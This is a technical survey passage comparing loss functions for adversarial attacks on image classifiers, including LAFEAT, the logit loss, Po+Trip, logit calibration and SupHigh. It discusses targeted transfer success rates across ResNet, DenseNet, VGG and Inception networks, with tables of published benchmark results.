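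A better loss on the final logits could also change the class weights. But every such loss gives a step that combines the same few gradients, one per class. The hidden classifier adds new gradients, which point to changes that disturb the hidden features even where the final logits hardly respond. Such a disturbance may grow in later layers and change the output.

LAFEAT drops the hidden branch from the loss whenever that branch is wrong, and puts all the weight on the final output. This avoids the failure in the two-branch example, where an averaged loss kept rewarding errors in a branch that the attack had already fooled. The full attack also tries several values of β and, after an untargeted run, targets each wrong class in turn.

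In a preliminary test, Yu, Gao and Xu ran PGD on the hidden classifiers alone, against seven published defences. The altered images often also fooled the final output, which the attack had not used. Yu, Gao and Xu take this as a sign that robust networks can have fragile hidden features. For some of these defences, though, part of the benefit may simply come from avoiding a badly scaled output layer. One of the seven, neural level sets, has logits so large that cross-entropy underflows at the final output. The classifiers that the attacker trains have logits of ordinary size, so they give a usable gradient.

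The full LAFEAT attack, with 100 steps and six values of β, was stronger than AutoAttack across a wide range of defences and needed fewer passes through the network in the worst case. It also matched the top entry on the public leaderboard for the TRADES network on CIFAR-10. The comparison with AutoAttack doesn't isolate the effect of the hidden branch, because LAFEAT also uses rescaled cross-entropy, which is nearly as strong as AutoAttack on many networks even without a hidden branch. The fairest baseline is the same attack with β fixed at 1, which keeps the rescaling, the step sizes and the targets but removes the extra branch.

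## Losses for attacks that must work on other networks

A targeted attack built on a substitute network, called the source, can succeed on the source but fail on the victim network. Two networks trained on the same photographs have different decision boundaries, so if the source only just classifies an altered image as a truck, the victim may still classify it as a cat. The attacker therefore needs a loss that keeps driving the image toward the target class after the attack on the source has succeeded.

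Untargeted attacks succeed more easily than targeted ones because any wrong class will do. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) used four networks to make altered images and submitted 100 of them to Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image recognition service. The true label disappeared from the results for 51 images, whether the loss was cross-entropy (CE) or the target's logit. The target label appeared for only 7 images with CE and 18 with the logit.

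Carlini and Wagner's κ already lets an attacker demand a larger lead, and so higher confidence. *Increased-confidence adversarial examples for deep learning counter-forensics* (2020) found that higher confidence improved transfer for some pairs of source and victim networks but made little difference for others.

### The gradient after success

Targeted CE gives the target class a weight of 1 − p_t and every other class a weight of −p_i. When the source gives the target a probability of 0.99, the target's weight is only 0.01. Zhao and colleagues replace CE with the logit loss,

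L = z_t

which has a weight of 1 for the target and 0 for every other class, however confident the source is.

Tests of the logit loss used 1,000 ImageNet-like images and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Every attack used momentum, smoothed gradients, and random resizing and padding of the image at each step. When attacks made on ResNet-50 were tested on DenseNet-121, the success rates after 20 steps were 26.9% with cross-entropy and 29.3% with the logit loss. After 300 steps, they were 42.6% and 72.5%. Earlier studies of targeted transfer typically stopped at 20 steps or fewer, which would have hidden most of the difference.

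The logit loss's advantage over CE also depends on the target class. When the target was the class the source network ranked second for the original image, CE succeeded more often, at 89.9% compared with 83.8%. When the target was the least likely of the 1,000 classes, the logit loss succeeded more often, at 52.8% compared with 25.1%.

### Poincaré distance and a triplet term

Before the logit loss, Li and colleagues had tried to stop the gradient from shrinking with a loss called Po+Trip. In the attacker's sign, it is

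L = −d(u, v) − λ · max(0, D_t − D_y + γ)

d(u, v) = arccosh( 1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)) )

D_i = 1 − |z_i| / ‖z‖

Here u is the list of logits divided by its norm, and v is the one-hot label of the target, reduced by 10⁻⁵ to avoid division by zero. The constant λ is the weight of the second term, and γ is the gap that term requires.

The first term uses the Poincaré distance, a hyperbolic distance that grows rapidly near the edge of the unit ball. Since v is almost on that edge, the gradient grows as u approaches it. The second term, the triplet loss, pushes the logits away from the true class until they are closer in angle to the target than to the true class by at least γ. On the cat photograph with truck as the target, D is 0.83 for truck and 0.31 for Persian cat, so the term is active.

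*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) explains that using the angle removes the influence of the logits' overall size. But doubling every logit then leaves both terms unchanged, so the attacker gains nothing from increasing a lead this way.

Po+Trip beat CE when attacks were transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, with a success rate of 54.7% after 300 steps. In the other direction it did worse, reaching 14.7% against 19.4% for CE. It was also sometimes worse than CE when the source was an ensemble of dissimilar networks. The attack Zhao and colleagues describe takes the sign of the gradient, which fixes the size of every step, so their suggested explanation, that Po+Trip's growing gradients make the steps too large, can't be right for that attack.

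### Calibrating the logits

Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, keep CE but shrink the logits before the softmax, so that p_t approaches 1 more slowly. They try two ways of doing so:

- Temperature calibration divides every logit by a constant τ.
- Margin calibration applies MIFPE's scaling with T = 1, dividing every logit by the current gap between the two largest.

The next table gives their success rates in percent after 300 steps, averaged over five runs.

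| Source → victim | CE | Po+Trip | Logit | CE, τ = 5 | CE, τ = 10 | Margin calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 42.7 | 54.8 | 71.8 | 77.8 | 77.0 | 76.5 |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 29.1 | 34.7 | 62.4 | 66.1 | 66.4 | 65.7 |
| ResNet-50 → Inception-v3 | 4.6 | 7.8 | 10.9 | 12.2 | 11.6 | 12.2 |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 18.4 | 15.0 | 43.5 | 47.5 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| VGG-16 → ResNet-50 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 11.6 | 6.9 | 9.7 | 12.0 |
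| Inception-v3 → ResNet-50 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

Calibrating the logit loss raises the attack's success rate on other networks by a few percentage points when the source network is ResNet-50 or DenseNet-121. No loss helps much when the source is Inception-v3.

The best setting depends on the source network. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024) points out that an attacker would therefore have to search for it with each new source network, and proposes a Gaussian-based calibration instead. This calibration also beat the logit loss.

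When τ is very large, CE is nearly equivalent to the logit loss. All the probabilities approach 1/C, so CE raises the target's logit z_t relative to the average logit, as the targeted form of normalised cross-entropy does. Since a trained network's logits add up to about zero, this is nearly the same as raising z_t alone. For attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the success rate was 72.3% at τ = 100 and 71.8% with the logit loss.

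With the least likely class as the target, margin calibration succeeded on only 23.0% of images, compared with 58.8% for τ = 5. This may be because the two largest logits early in such an attack both belong to classes other than the target. If they are less than 1 apart, dividing by the gap enlarges the logits.

Weng and colleagues got 7.0% for plain CE in this test, far below the 25.1% that Zhao and colleagues found for the same two networks. Both papers got almost the same result for the logit loss, so the doubt is about the comparison with CE.

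Calibration also helps when a generator, a network trained to output perturbations, replaces the step-by-step attack. With ResNet-50 as the source, a temperature of 5 raised the average success rate on four other networks from 76.0% to 90.2%.

### Lowering other high-confidence classes

The logit loss may raise related classes along with the target. SupHigh, short for "high-confidence label suppressing", lowers the classes that the source still considers likely. Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Everywhere Attack*, give its update direction as

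∇(z_t − β₁ z_y) − β₂ · [∇ Σ_h z_h]⊥

The sum runs over the other high-confidence classes, and β₁ and β₂ set the strength of the suppression. The symbol ⊥ means that the attacker keeps only the part of the second gradient perpendicular to the first, so to a first approximation, lowering the other classes' scores can't undo progress on z_t − β₁ z_y.

The result is still a weighted sum of logit gradients, because removing the parallel part only adds a multiple of the first gradient. The class weights now depend on how the gradients overlap as well as on the logits.

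### Gradient size or gradient direction?

PGD does not use the gradient's size, which weakens the usual explanation that these gains arise because CE's gradient vanishes. At τ = 100, the gradient is about a hundredth the size of the logit loss's, yet the attack works equally well.

Numerical error is an unlikely cause in these tests. Weng and colleagues found that under CE, the target's lead on ResNet-50 levels off at about 10. With a single rival, 1 − p_t is then about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, and 32-bit rounding changes it by at most about 0.1%. Complete underflow would require a lead of over 100.

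Momentum could matter, depending on whether the code divides each gradient by its total size before adding it to the running sum. Zhao and colleagues' formula does this, so the size has no effect. The algorithm that Zeng and colleagues print doesn't. Without the division, if a pixel's first 20 gradients are all about 1 and later ones are −0.01, it takes 2,000 of the later ones to reverse the pixel's direction. CE would then keep repeating its early steps. The temperature tests can't rule this out, because a higher τ also slows the decay of the gradient.

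Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, ruled out this possibility by attacking ResNet-50 without momentum and rescaling every step to the same total size. Over 250 steps, CE still raised the target's logit only to a certain level, while the logit loss raised it much further. Since the steps were the same size, the difference must come mainly from their direction.

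One explanation for the limit is numerical precision, on the grounds that a 32-bit gradient becomes zero below about 10⁻⁸. But 32-bit numbers don't round to zero until about 10⁻⁴⁵, so a gradient of 10⁻⁸ still has a usable sign.

CE nevertheless changed the source's prediction fastest, in 55 steps on average, compared with 80 for the logit loss and 95 for a targeted margin with κ = 20. Ozbulak and colleagues expect CE's examples to transfer less well, but they didn't measure transfer.

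The targeted margin has been tested on transfer, and its gradient doesn't fade unless the attacker caps it. Zhao and colleagues report that it did 20% worse than the logit loss on average with ResNet-50 as the source. Over the three victims, the logit loss averaged 48.2% success and CE 25.7%, a gap of 22.5 points. The margin is about 10 points below the logit loss if "20%" is relative, and 20 points below if it means percentage points. Gradient direction would then account for between two-fifths and nine-tenths of the gap. Momentum and the choice of rivals could account for the rest.

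Suppose an attack on the cat photograph has raised the truck logit to 9.17 and left the other logits unchanged, so that truck has a probability of 0.99. The table shows how the directions then differ, giving each class's weight divided by truck's.

| Class | CE | CE, τ = 5 | Targeted margin | Logit loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck (target) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Persian cat (true) | −0.56 | −0.33 | −1 | 0 |
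| Siamese cat | −0.34 | −0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| Tabby cat | −0.08 | −0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| Speed sign | −0.02 | −0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| Truck's actual weight | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |

If brightening a pixel raises the truck logit at a rate of 1.0 and the Persian and Siamese logits at 1.2, PGD darkens the pixel under CE and the margin, and brightens it under the other two losses. With CE and the margin, PGD passes up a change that would raise the target's logit whenever that change would raise the leading rivals' logits more.

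Losses that reward the target's lead over other classes may transfer worse because they discourage features the classes share. A wheel, for example, is evidence for both a truck and a bus. An attack that must keep increasing truck's lead over bus will stop adding wheels and instead add whatever separates the two classes in the source network, which another network may not use. Zhao and colleagues found some support for this by computing one perturbation per target class from a plain grey image and adding it to 1,000 photographs. On VGG-16, perturbations made with the logit loss produced the target class for 65.9% of the photographs, compared with 20.1% for those made with CE. The logit loss's patterns also looked more like the target.

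However, lowering the other classes' logits isn't harmful in itself. CE with τ = 5 also lowers them, yet it outperforms the logit loss when attacks are crafted on ResNet-50. It spreads the reduction over many classes, whereas plain CE concentrates it on a few.

### How much the loss contributes

Zeng and colleagues tested several losses with and without an input transformation, which makes it possible to compare the two kinds of change. Their "everywhere" attack cuts the image into 16 blocks, picks nine at random at each step, and pads each one to full size. It then aims all nine and the whole image at the target, so each step processes ten images instead of one. The hope is that the victim will find the target in whichever part of the image it relies on. These are average success rates over four victims after 200 steps, in percent:

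| Source | CE | Logit | Calibrated | SupHigh | CE + everywhere | Logit + everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21.1 | 38.6 | 39.9 | 40.9 | 36.8 | 49.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 8.7 | 24.2 | 24.4 | 26.6 | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| VGG-16 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 6.8 | 8.2 | 10.2 | 15.2 |
| Inception-v3 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 6.0 | 8.4 |

Replacing CE with the logit loss adds between 0.6 and 17.5 points. The later losses add at most 2.4 more. The transformation adds 6 to 14 points when used with the logit loss. On three of the four sources, CE with the transformation beats every loss without it.

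All of these attacks already resize and pad the image at random, so the gains from the loss come on top of this transformation. Zhao and colleagues found that it made the largest difference to targeted transfer, which stayed poor with momentum or gradient smoothing alone.

Changing the intermediate features has a similar effect. Clean feature mixup, which blends in features from other images during the attack, averaged 60.9% from ResNet-50 without the everywhere scheme, 20 points above SupHigh. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) adds a term that rewards similarity between the features of the whole image and those of a cropped part. Adding this term helped less with the logit loss, which the paper attributes to the loss growing without limit while the similarity term is bounded.

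Adjusting an image using a network's hidden features can also make the original loss matter less. *Two Heads Are Better Than One: Averaging along Fine-Tuning to Improve Targeted Transferability* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2024) takes a finished altered image, adjusts it for a few more steps using one hidden layer, and averages the results. For attacks transferred from DenseNet-121 to VGG-16, this raised the success rate from 11.3% to 50.3% with CE and from 37.1% to 53.2% with the logit loss, narrowing the gap from 26 points to 3. From VGG-16 to ResNet-50, the gap stayed at about 10 points. The adjustment favours features that raise the target's logit, so some of CE's improvement may come from switching to a logit objective at the end.

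The choice of source network can matter as much as the loss. In the same paper, replacing the ordinary ResNet-50 with one given very mild adversarial training raised the logit loss's success rate on Inception-v3 from 9.1% to 26.1%, and CE's from 3.9% to 14.4%. On VGG-16, however, the replacement lowered both losses' success rates by about 6 percentage points.

The broadest recent comparison is *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a February 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues. They ran targeted attacks for 300 steps on ResNet-50 and tested them on 12 other systems, five of them defences. Their published averages include results on ResNet-50, which hides how poorly some attacks transfer, so the table lists those results separately from the results on the other systems.

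| Attack | What it changes | Success on the source | Average on the other 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Po+Trip | loss | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Logit loss | loss | 57.2 | 11.2 |
| Calibrated logits | loss | 56.5 | 11.0 |
| Feature-space fine-tuning | features | 97.3 | 6.3 |
| Clean feature mixup | features | 99.1 | 32.4 |
| Everywhere | input | 99.8 | 36.4 |
| L2T | input | 100.0 | 53.0 |

L2T, which learns a combination of image transformations at each step, has the highest average even though it was designed for untargeted attacks. Wang and colleagues write that Po+Trip and feature-space fine-tuning improve on the logit losses, and that attacking intermediate features consistently works better than attacking logits. Their figures support this only for clean feature mixup.

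The logit loss had a 57.2% success rate on its own source network, which is odd because Zhao and colleagues found that it almost always succeeded there. The loss never compares the target class with other classes, so it can raise another class even further. Wang and colleagues also recommend newer pretrained weights for ResNet-50, which may respond differently. They warn against comparing attacks from different categories. The benchmark has no targeted CE baseline, so it can't measure how much a better loss improves an attack.

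When the attacker has full access to the victim, the loss makes a smaller difference. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, presented at the ESANN conference in April 2026, describes a version of Auto-PGD that starts with CE, briefly pushes away from one unlikely class, and continues with DLR. On eight networks, it lowered robust accuracy by 0.7 to 6.0 points more than CE alone did. On one large CIFAR-10 network, it left robust accuracy at 70.74%, compared with 70.73% for the targeted version, and took about a seventh of the time. The attack was weaker with DLR first and CE afterwards. Al-Najjar and Jelasity, who wrote the paper, cite logit calibration as a way to improve transfer, but tested their own attack only with full access.
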